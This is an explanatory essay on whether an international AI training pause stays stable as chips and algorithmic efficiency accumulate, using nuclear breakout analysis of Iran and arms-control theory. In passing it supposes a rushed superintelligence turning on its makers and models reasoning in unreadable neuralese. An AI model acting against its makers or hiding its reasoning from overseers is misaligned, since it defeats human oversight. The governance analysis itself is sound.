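# Why an AI pause may become harder to keep as unused training capacity builds up

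## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI pause, or halt, is a stop on training AI systems beyond some set limit. Governments might agree on one among themselves or impose one on their own companies. Supporters want time for research on keeping advanced AI under control and for institutions to adapt. Many proposals would stop only training. Chip factories would keep producing chips, and researchers would keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power. After some years, developers could build systems far more capable than any they have built.

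Several writers have concluded that this growing gap makes a halt harder to keep the longer it lasts. A government that breaks the halt in the fifth year can make a larger advance in less time than one that breaks it in the first, so others have less time to notice and react. If that is right, a first year without violations is weak evidence that the halt will hold in the fifth.

### Terms

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. A training run on ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for a hundred days uses about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A simple example of a pause is a treaty that forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty would allow the hundred-day run, which is just under the limit, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

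Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method lets a model reach the same test results with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.

Overhang is the gap between what developers could train, with the chips and methods available, and what they have trained. Suppose that after some years of the treaty, the largest developer owns enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and methods have become ten times as efficient. It could train a model that would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP when the treaty began. If nobody has trained anything new, the overhang is a factor of a hundred. If developers have used the better methods in runs up to the old limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they have legally used a factor of ten, and a factor of ten remains. A tightening limit, meaning a cap that falls as efficiency rises, would prevent those gains and leave the whole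 hundredfold overhang in place. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses the word in much the same sense, for how far leading labs could quickly raise capabilities if they chose to and the rules let them. The word also has several other uses.

Defection means breaking the halt while others keep it. A government can defect openly, by withdrawing from the treaty and restarting its training runs the same day, or in secret. A covert project is secret training on undeclared chips.

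Breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, is a rapid move from a permitted position to a forbidden capability, made before others can stop it. A country might have a hundred thousand chips legally serving customers in an inspected data centre, then lock out the inspectors and use every chip for training. Breakout time is the time from the start of that move to the forbidden capability. The response window is the time in which another party can still detect the breakout and respond effectively. If breakout takes ten months and an effective response takes four, the others have to notice within six months.

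### Five premises and a conclusion

With those terms the argument goes as follows.

1. During a halt, what developers could train keeps growing, because chips accumulate and methods improve.
2. A defector can turn that potential into actual capability quickly.
3. The resulting lead is worth having.
4. Detection and response do not speed up to match.
5. The value of staying in the halt does not rise enough to compensate.

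So the halt grows less stable the longer it lasts.

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. Let S be what a party gains from staying in a halt that holds, W what it gains from a successful breakout, L what it loses if the others catch it in time, and q the chance that they do. Staying in is the better choice as long as S ≥ (1 − q)W − qL, which rearranges to

q ≥ (W − S) / (W + L).

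With invented values of S = 2, W = 10 and L = 5, the others need at least a 53% chance of catching a breakout in time. If the overhang doubles W to 20, they need 72%. A shorter breakout time also lowers the actual q, unless inspectors and governments get faster too. A rise in S can offset both effects. With W at 20 and S at 12, a 32% chance is enough. The conclusion therefore depends on how these quantities change relative to each other, and growth in the overhang determines only some of those changes.

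Premise 1 is close to arithmetic if a halt does not restrict chips and research, and weaker if it does. Premise 2 is much more open to dispute. Stein-Perlman described two simple models of what happens when a lab resumes training after a halt. In one, the lab catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where. A very large training run goes better if the lab did one a tenth the size the year before, and a lab under a halt misses that practice. It also misses the revenue, recruits and AI research tools that each generation of models provides for the next. The more these losses matter, the less a defector can do with idle chips.

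In premise 3, the size of the prize depends on whether the lead is decisive, meaning too large for rivals to undo, and on whether the defector expects to control what it builds. A government has little reason to want to be first to superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) if it thinks a rushed one would probably turn on its makers.

Premise 4 can also fail. Large training runs get harder to distinguish from other chip use as total compute grows, but monitoring may improve, a point also made in the AI Impacts essay. Premise 5 looks weakest where a halt brings visible benefits, such as safety research that makes the eventual restart less dangerous. It looks stronger once the parties stop trusting each other, because S is only worth having if the halt holds. A party that expects its rival to defect should therefore give S a lower value, even if it is content with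 the halt itself.

### The separate worry about what happens afterwards

The stability argument concerns whether a pause will last until the authorities choose to lift it. The better-known objection is that once they lift it, developers will use all the accumulated chips and methods at once, and capability will jump faster than safety researchers or governments can follow.

Either worry could be justified without the other. Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in small steps over several years, but a defector would not wait for the steps. A halt could also hold perfectly until it expires and then end in a scramble. The two worries also depend on different evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while compute keeps growing and then resumes. The lab crosses the later milestones faster than it would have without the pause,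 which can lower total risk because it spends less time at each dangerous level. In the model, a pause reduces risk if it starts before month 12.8 and adds to it if it starts later. The result for early pauses assumes that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. That assumption has no bearing on whether a rival would cheat during the pause.

Stein-Perlman's essay argues that an overhang of unused training capacity does not matter if a policy is stable and nobody can evade it, since labs are bound by the policy whatever they could do without it. In his view, overhang is dangerous only if someone evades the rules or a government suddenly reverses them. He is right about that, but according to the stability argument, the overhang is itself partly a cause of evasion and reversal, so one cannot assume a stable halt in order to conclude that the overhang is harmless.

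### From the 2023 debate to two proposals

Most of these ideas were already circulating in 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, ran a week of essays for and against an AI pause. One opponent of a pause argued mainly that if the rules covered software but not hardware, faster chips would accumulate and all become available for training on the day the pause ended. The stability argument appeared only as items in a longer list: enforcement would get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller, and progress in countries outside the pause would set a deadline for those inside it. Matthew Barnett, another contributor, considered an indefinite pause and raised nearly the opposite danger, that institutions strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt might become a permanent tyranny. The two concerns are connected, because if keeping a halt takes more surveillance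 each year, a long halt ends up either easy to evade or very intrusive.

What the 2023 debate mostly lacked was a detailed agreement to test the argument on. Two have appeared since.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such an agreement, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training at thresholds set in FLOP and restrict dangerous AI research. People would keep access to current, safe applications. Because the parties do not trust each other, verification is central to the scheme. The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without the risks that prompted it, which might be a long time. The restrictions on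 research address premise 1 directly, because they are meant to slow the growth in algorithmic efficiency that would otherwise erode the cap.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, recommended Plan A in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario. The plan mainly aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make each other more capable at an accelerating pace. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, outlines the steps. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, the whole world stops all new training runs for a time, and training then resumes under rules that make AI research public. After that, capability rises mainly through more compute, while the parties hold back progress in software. When systems reach the level of top human experts, the parties pause again. To deter cheating, each side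 keeps its data centres where the other can destroy them.

Accounts of the dates differ, partly because the plan contains more than one restraint. The scenario's timeline opens with the US-China agreement in 2029. The AI Futures Project puts superintelligence in 2040, and in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a game-theoretic study of such agreements, dates the pause at expert level to 2035 and the restart to 2040. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, counts from about 2030, when the restraint on software begins. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes in *Introducing Plan A* a pause in the mid-2030s followed by about ten years of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). That does not fit his own date of around 2040 for handing some powers of government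 to aligned AIs. The most consistent reading is an agreement in 2029, restraint on software from about 2030, a pause in capability from 2035 and a restart in 2040. Compute grows throughout, about a hundredfold by 2033 according to Davidson.

Plan A accepts that international agreements decay. In passages that hardlyworking1 quotes, it says that even a well-implemented full shutdown would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and gives this as a reason to keep moving towards superintelligence under supervision. Plan A would itself involve a build-up of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, said in an interview excerpted by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal failed, the parties would race with perhaps ten or a hundred times more compute than if they had never agreed.

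### Three effects of a growing overhang

Davidson calls this stock of unused potential "dry tinder" and distinguishes two worries about it. The first is that if the deal breaks down, the intelligence explosion that follows will be riskier. The second is that the pause itself is unstable, because a single project could secretly run an intelligence explosion, reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive lead. Anyone who fears this is tempted to go first.

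The second worry covers three effects that are easy to confuse. First, the prize can get larger, meaning that a defector ends up with more capability than it could have reached earlier. Plan A adds to the prize by letting companies research new algorithms but requiring them to publish the results. A consortium then decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use, so, as Forethought's critique points out, a defector would already have the banned methods available. Second, breakout time can get shorter even if the prize stays the same. In Gan's account, a country advancing in secret reaches the frozen frontier sooner as compute grows, although the capability gap it has to close is the same as on the first day. Third, the number of actors able to break out can rise. Alexander argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, no agreement between distrustful parties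 can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

The causes and remedies also differ. If two governments hold nearly all the chips in inspected data centres, adding chips shortens their breakout time but doesn't enable anyone else to break out. Better algorithms enable new actors to do so even if the world's stock of chips never grows. Faster warning helps against a known rival that can break out sooner, but it does little against a project that inspectors haven't found. A heavier penalty can offset a larger gain from defecting, provided the defector believes the others will still be able to impose it.

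## How the gap between permitted and possible training grows

Premise 1 is that what developers could train keeps growing during a halt. Companies may keep buying chips to serve people who use existing models. Researchers may find ways to reach a given capability with less compute. And if the rules allow research on a technique but forbid its use, there will be a growing stock of known methods that a defector could adopt at once. A halt can restrict any of these, so how fast the gap grows depends a good deal on what the halt covers.

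### Installed chips

According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research institute Epoch AI, buyers worldwide have accumulated AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia processor that analysts use as a unit of computing power. One per cent of that capacity, with each H100 equivalent sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a hundred days. That is thirteen times the 10²⁶ limit in the first section's example treaty, so a halt at that level would begin with far more hardware than any legal training run could use.

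The stock is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives average growth of about 3.3x a year since 2022. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the latest year's growth at 2.6x. This is consistent with sales data, which show that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project Europe 2031, projects that growth will fall to 1.25x a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

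The size of a single training run depends more on the computing power one developer can assemble than on the world total, and large developers' computing power has grown faster than that total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year.

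### Better training methods

The usual figure for gains in algorithmic efficiency comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text.

Most later estimates are higher. In October 2026 the estimates still differed by an order of magnitude, as Tadepalli (2026) pointed out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated 6x a year by its main method and 10x or 20x by two others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given test score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line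 implied 16x a year and a weighted average implied 60x. At the lower end, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found about 3.5x, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2x to 6x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews much of this work and gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This includes gains from post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant or a better reasoner.

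Part of the disagreement is about what to count, which matters for a halt. Many of the largest measured gains are catch-up gains, in which a developer reaches a capability that a bigger model already has. One way is distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several published figures near 3x or 4x agree only by coincidence, since they measure different things, and that distillation explains most of one of them.

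Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up, but it cannot by itself take anyone past the best existing model, which stays the same during a halt. The part of measured progress that comes from distillation therefore doesn't help a defector that wants to go beyond that model, so figures like 16x or 60x a year probably overstate how fast the defector's potential grows. They are more relevant to how many other actors could match the best existing model.

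An algorithmic improvement can save more compute in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the historical gains in training efficiency. They took a small modern language model, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 10x. The researchers then trained models of many sizes using both the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. On Epoch AI's reading of the results, it was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

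Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 2023 training budgets and accounted for a total gain of 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more in larger runs. The exact share is uncertain because the extrapolation goes several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

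If the pattern holds, a cap on training compute also slows growth in efficiency. Developers no longer get the extra gains that come with each increase in scale, and researchers have trouble recognising ideas that would help only in bigger runs. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But tests under the cap could also understate what a defector would gain. Suppose researchers discover a method like the transformer during a halt, and it gives a sixfold efficiency gain in the largest permitted run. For a defector with thirty times the compute, the same method might give a 26-fold gain.

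Better data is another source of gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by 12x over the period, and better recipes cut it by 3.7x. Together, they raised efficiency by only 1.57x a year. Patel and Han think recipes mattered more than these figures suggest, because much of the research on them helped stop very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs cannot show. They also suspect that selecting data carefully helps small models more than large ones. Even so, a pause that restricted research on algorithms but not on data would leave a large gap in its research controls.

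### Techniques that are known but forbidden

Banning a technique doesn't remove the knowledge of how to use it, and Plan A would deliberately add to that knowledge by publishing algorithms while banning their use. A likely candidate for a ban is neuralese, in which a model does its intermediate reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read. Forethought says one benefit of Plan A is that developers could run very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that use neuralese. But unless researchers learn to make neuralese safe, any defector could still use it for as long as the ban lasted.

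A single technique can greatly increase efficiency. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were equivalent to roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests, according to a figure that Epoch AI cites. If a treaty had allowed research on that method but banned its use, a defector could have made the same gain without inventing anything.

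These techniques are already counted in the growth in efficiency, so multiplying them in again would count them twice. The ban prevents permitted models from using any of the gain from these techniques, so all of it stays in the overhang.

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict the research itself. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a whitelist that would limit monitored training runs to algorithms from before the agreement. The stock of forbidden algorithms would then include only those that people discovered in breach of the rules. MIRI admits that this is a gamble that illicit research will make too little progress to matter.

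### A 24-month example

A simple calculation shows why a halt's coverage matters. Suppose the compute available to the leading developers doubles every six months and efficiency triples every year. Over 24 months, compute grows 16-fold (2⁴) and efficiency 9-fold (3²). The right-hand column below instead assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year, the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI compute.

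| What the halt stops | Growth in potential, compute doubling every six months | Growth in potential, compute growing 2.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 16 × 9 = 144 times | about 61 times |
| Large runs and research on methods | 16 times | about 7 times |
| Large runs, research and additions to the chip stock | none | none |

All of these rates are assumptions. The 144-fold case means growth of 12x a year, close to the 10x that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls a conservative estimate of current growth in hardware, investment and algorithms combined. If compute grows 2.6x a year, Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth, 10x a year, would raise the 61-fold figure to about 680-fold, and the low end of its interval, 2x a year, would lower it to 27-fold. Multiplying compute growth by efficiency growth also assumes that the two are independent, which is wrong if a method's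 value depends on the scale of the training run.

The complete freeze in the bottom row stops the overhang from growing, but it does not remove the capacity that exists on the first day.

In practice, even a full ban would not stop all progress. Smugglers move chips, researchers work in private, and permitted work on medical or driving systems may turn up methods that are useful more generally. Suppose that under a full ban the chip stock still grows by 20% a year and efficiency by 50%. Potential training then multiplies by 1.8 each year. After two years it has grown 3.2 times, compared with 144 times under a halt on training alone. After ten years it has grown about 360 times, which is more than the two-year growth under a halt on training alone.

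### Plan A's schedule

Plan A deliberately lets the chip stock grow. Its supplement, which Forethought quotes, has compute rising by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (about 5x) from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year (1.26x to 2x) from 2034 to 2040. Forethought calculates that compute increases a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040.

Growth of 5x a year is nearly twice the current rate, and it would come when Europe 2031 forecasts that growth will have almost stopped by recent standards. Plan A's scenario also includes robots that could build chip factories quickly, which may explain some of the difference. If the robots don't explain it, the build-up would be much smaller than the schedule implies.

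Nor is the whole ten-thousandfold increase an overhang, since developers may put the extra compute to use until the pause at expert level. If the pause runs from 2035 to 2040, the later growth rates imply that compute rises between 3 and 32 times while capability stands still. The forbidden algorithms come on top of that. (The larger total still matters for how fast a defector could move, because it could run far more AI researchers at once.)

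Forethought would tentatively start the other way round, by banning new chip capacity while letting capability rise slowly through better software. This is partly because governments could reverse that choice more easily. They could bring more chips online later if the software route looked unsafe, but people would be very reluctant to destroy data centres and factories they had already built. The disadvantage is that software leaks more easily to secret projects.

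### Would a halt slow the build-up itself?

These calculations mostly assume that existing growth rates will continue, but a pause might change those rates. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives capabilities. Companies would spend less on chip research, new factories, algorithms and the software that supports large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. The overhang would then grow more slowly than extrapolation suggests. But the essay concedes that a sharp jump after a pause would be less surprising if the pause restricted only one input and the others continued as before.

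Halting only the largest training runs comes fairly close to that exception, because chip buyers have plenty of other uses for their hardware. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs, and people would still want to run existing models. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to late 2026, faster than the chip stock, because newer hardware does that work more efficiently. If a shortage of lithography machines already limits chip production, a moderate fall in orders might shorten the backlog without reducing output much.

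The objection has more force against a long halt. Some of today's spending on chips is a bet on models that do not exist yet, and investors who expected a ten-year pause would make fewer such bets, though nobody knows how many fewer. But the stock of chips can keep growing even if sales fall. A stock that grows 2.6x a year is adding chips at an annual rate of about 96% of its current size. Ignoring the chips that owners retire, the stock would still nearly triple in two years if sales stayed flat from the day the halt began, and nearly double if sales halved.

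The objection is stronger for methods, because research depends on experiments that a halt might forbid. AI Impacts noted that larger runs unlock some algorithmic improvements and that others only become worthwhile at larger scale. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of effort on a model as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Stein-Perlman also doubted that a lab could make up the loss by moving its staff from scaling to algorithms. An OpenAI researcher cited by Epoch AI has described many ideas that work in small runs but fail in large ones, and a lab under a cap would find it harder to identify these.

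How much this matters depends on the cap. The example limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow experiments using about 25 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model from 2025. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ is well below that model's training compute, so it would cut off much more of the evidence that researchers now rely on, even without a separate ban on research. A cap may also hinder work on data less than work on model designs. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

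A halt on large runs would probably slow progress in both chips and methods, with methods slowing more. If chip sales stayed flat and efficiency grew by only 1.5x a year, half the usual rate, the amount of training that is possible would still rise about 6.5 times in two years.

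## Breakout in arms control

A growing overhang can shorten breakout time, which nuclear negotiators have been estimating for decades. Their best-documented case is Iran's uranium enrichment programme.

### Calculating Iran's breakout time

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5%, and nuclear weapons need about 90%. Iran raises the share with centrifuges that spin uranium hexafluoride gas to separate the isotopes. Its breakout time is the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 27 kilograms, not counting the further time needed to build the bomb.

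The estimate depends mainly on how many centrifuges Iran has, how good they are, and how much enriched uranium it already holds. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from 2015, Olli Heinonen put the work for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU, starting from natural uranium. Heinonen had been a deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. So

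breakout time in years = SWU still needed ÷ (centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year).

With 9,000 IR-1s, each doing 1 SWU a year, the answer is 0.56 years, or just under seven months.

A stock of enriched uranium shortens the breakout time because Iran has already done part of the work. Heinonen calculated that a large stock at 3.5% would cut the time for 9,000 machines to three months, which implies about 2,250 SWU still to do. At 20%, about 90% of the work is already done, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). At 60%, roughly 100 SWU remain, based on the standard formula for separative work. The table applies these figures to 5,060 IR-1s, the number a 2015 agreement allowed Iran to use for enrichment. It assumes that Iran has enough of each material and ignores the time needed to rearrange the machines.

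| Starting material | SWU still needed | Breakout time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,000 | 12 months |
| 3.5% enriched | 2,250 | 5 months |
| 20% enriched | 500 | 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 100 | 1 week |

Adding machines is a much slower route to the same result. With its stock held at the permitted 300 kilograms of 3.5% material, Iran would have needed 13 times as many IR-1s to break out in four weeks, by the calculation in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*

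### Why negotiators wanted a year

Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran's breakout time was two or three months. US negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official at the time, later explained that a year was meant to give other countries enough time to organise a response. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites this explanation and quotes a State Department official who said the figure had helped in "selling it politically".

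Heinonen divided a one-year breakout time into time to detect a violation and time to act on it. If Iran did not hide the violation, inspectors would probably notice within two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory analysis of dust and other samples would take at least two months, and a second round another month. Iran could then argue for many more months about whether it had broken the rules. Three months of detection would leave nine for diplomacy, sanctions or an attack.

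The 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, reached the target by restricting several inputs at once. Early that year, Iran had 18,458 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,008 of a more advanced type installed, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The agreement cut this to 6,104 IR-1s, of which 5,060 were allowed to enrich uranium. It also limited enrichment to 3.67% and the stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, far too little for a bomb.

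The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. Limits on enrichment capacity would have started to expire in January 2026, and breakout time would then have fallen. Heinonen also warned that research on better centrifuges could shorten it. The newest designs were expected to produce ten to twenty times the output of an IR-1.

### What happened after 2018

Iran was complying with the agreement when President Trump took the United States out of it in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The estimates below come from the Arms Control Association, Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), and US officials cited by the Congressional Research Service.

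| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2013, before the interim deal | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016 to early 2019 | about 12 months |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) |
| March 2022 | as little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week |

State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that a return to the agreement would have lengthened Iran's breakout time again, but to less than a year. Iran could have given up its uranium and dismantled its new centrifuges, but its engineers had learned to run more efficient machines and would have used them in any breakout attempt.

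For at least three years before June 2025, Iran was about a week away from having enough material for one bomb, but US intelligence judged in 2025 that it was not building a weapon. The Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. It also pointed out that one untested bomb has little military value. A government that wanted several would need more material and time, and would run a greater risk of discovery.

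Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. They had other motives besides breakout time, but the bombing suggests that a short response window can also lead to a preemptive attack, because a government may fear that it could not react to a breakout in time.

The strikes bought some time. US intelligence had thought that Iran could build a complete weapon in three to six months, and afterwards raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, published in May 2026. A second US-Israeli campaign, which began in February 2026, did not change it. (These figures include building the bomb, so they are not comparable with the table.)

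Nobody outside Iran can now fill in the formula with much confidence. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If enriched further, 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs. Most of the stock is in containers the size of scuba tanks, as Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) notes, so Iran could move it without heavy equipment. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran readmit them, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*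 (2026).

The Iranian case only partly supports the stability argument. The agreement collapsed because a new US president disliked it, even though breakout time was then at its longest. But the uranium and experience Iran accumulated over the following years made the agreement harder to restore and gave outsiders less time to react.

### What it takes to deter a violation

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) treats arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. They still share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting the damage if one comes, and spending less on preparing for it. An agreement should therefore reduce the temptation to strike first, but having fewer weapons does not always do that. Schelling thought it an open question whether the two sides should bargain for fewer arms, more arms or different ones.

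In a 1962 essay, Schelling extended this reasoning to total disarmament. Countries that have scrapped their weapons still know how to make them. Whether disarmament is stable depends mainly on whether the first country to rearm could gain a decisive lead before the rest caught up. Developers under an AI halt would be in much the same position.

Even good inspection does not remove the temptation to violate an agreement. Fred Iklé, then at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He examined four possible consequences: hostile world opinion, a political reaction in the injured country, military measures that restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further. He returned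 to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called this the fundamental question about compliance.

Iklé had good historical reason for doubt. When Germany openly broke the limits of the Versailles treaty in 1935, Britain responded with a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% the size of Britain's. In the inequality from the first section, detection helps only if it leads to a response that reduces the violator's gain W or imposes the loss L. An overhang makes restoring the balance, Iklé's third consequence, harder. If a violator can turn idle chips into a large lead within weeks, the injured country may restart its own training too late to catch up.

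US officials later combined these concerns into a standard for treaty verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. The next administration applied the same test to START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

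This test allows small violations. When both countries had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles would have changed very little. But during an AI halt, the threshold for a significant violation can fall as methods improve. A secret cluster that was too small to matter in the first year may be able to train a dangerous model in the fifth.

### Promises that stop being credible

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why two governments that understand each other perfectly may still fail to keep a bargain when one side expects to become weaker.

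Suppose countries A and B divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period keeps all of it in both. A would have an 80% chance of winning that war and would lose 0.2 from the fighting either way, so it expects 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 from attacking now. In the second period, A's chance of winning will be only 20%, and it would lose 0.1 from the fighting. B can offer A at most 1 in the first period. In the second, B has no reason to offer more than A could get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks. B would like to promise a larger share later, but A knows that B would not keep the promise once it was stronger. If A's chance of winning fell only to 60%, peace could be worth up to 1.5 to A, and they could reach a deal.

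This model fits an AI halt best when one country builds up chips or expertise faster than the other. The slower country might break the halt early because it expects that it won't be able to respond later.

If both sides' potential grows at the same rate, another mechanism in Powell's article is more relevant. Let p be A's chance of winning when neither side has the advantage of surprise, f the amount that moving first adds to either side's chance, and a and b the costs of war to each. The prize is worth 1. For peace to hold, A must receive at least p + f − a, and B at least 1 − p + f − b. Those demands add up to more than the whole prize when

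2f > a + b.

No division can then satisfy both sides. An overhang that increases the advantage of moving first could therefore break an agreement between equals, even if neither was gaining on the other. To prevent this, the consequences of defecting would have to become more severe as the overhang grew.

### When inspection is itself a threat

More inspection cannot always compensate for these problems. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues, as Gan summarises it, that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who can prove that a country has no hidden missiles may also learn where its permitted ones are. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely accept, there is no deal, even though a deal would save both sides money. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in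 Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

Iran is a more recent example. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day instead. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Whether or not the declaration was connected to the attack, Iran now has an obvious reason to be less open about the plant's location.

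An AI agreement would face the same problem with data centres. A complete register of them would also be a list of targets, and inspectors checking a training run might learn valuable methods. A growing overhang could make this worse, because shorter response windows call for closer inspection and there are more valuable secrets for inspectors to see. Gan's estimates of the resources needed to monitor an AI pause leave out these security risks.

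### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They had signed no treaty, and no inspectors checked whether they were preparing to start again. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

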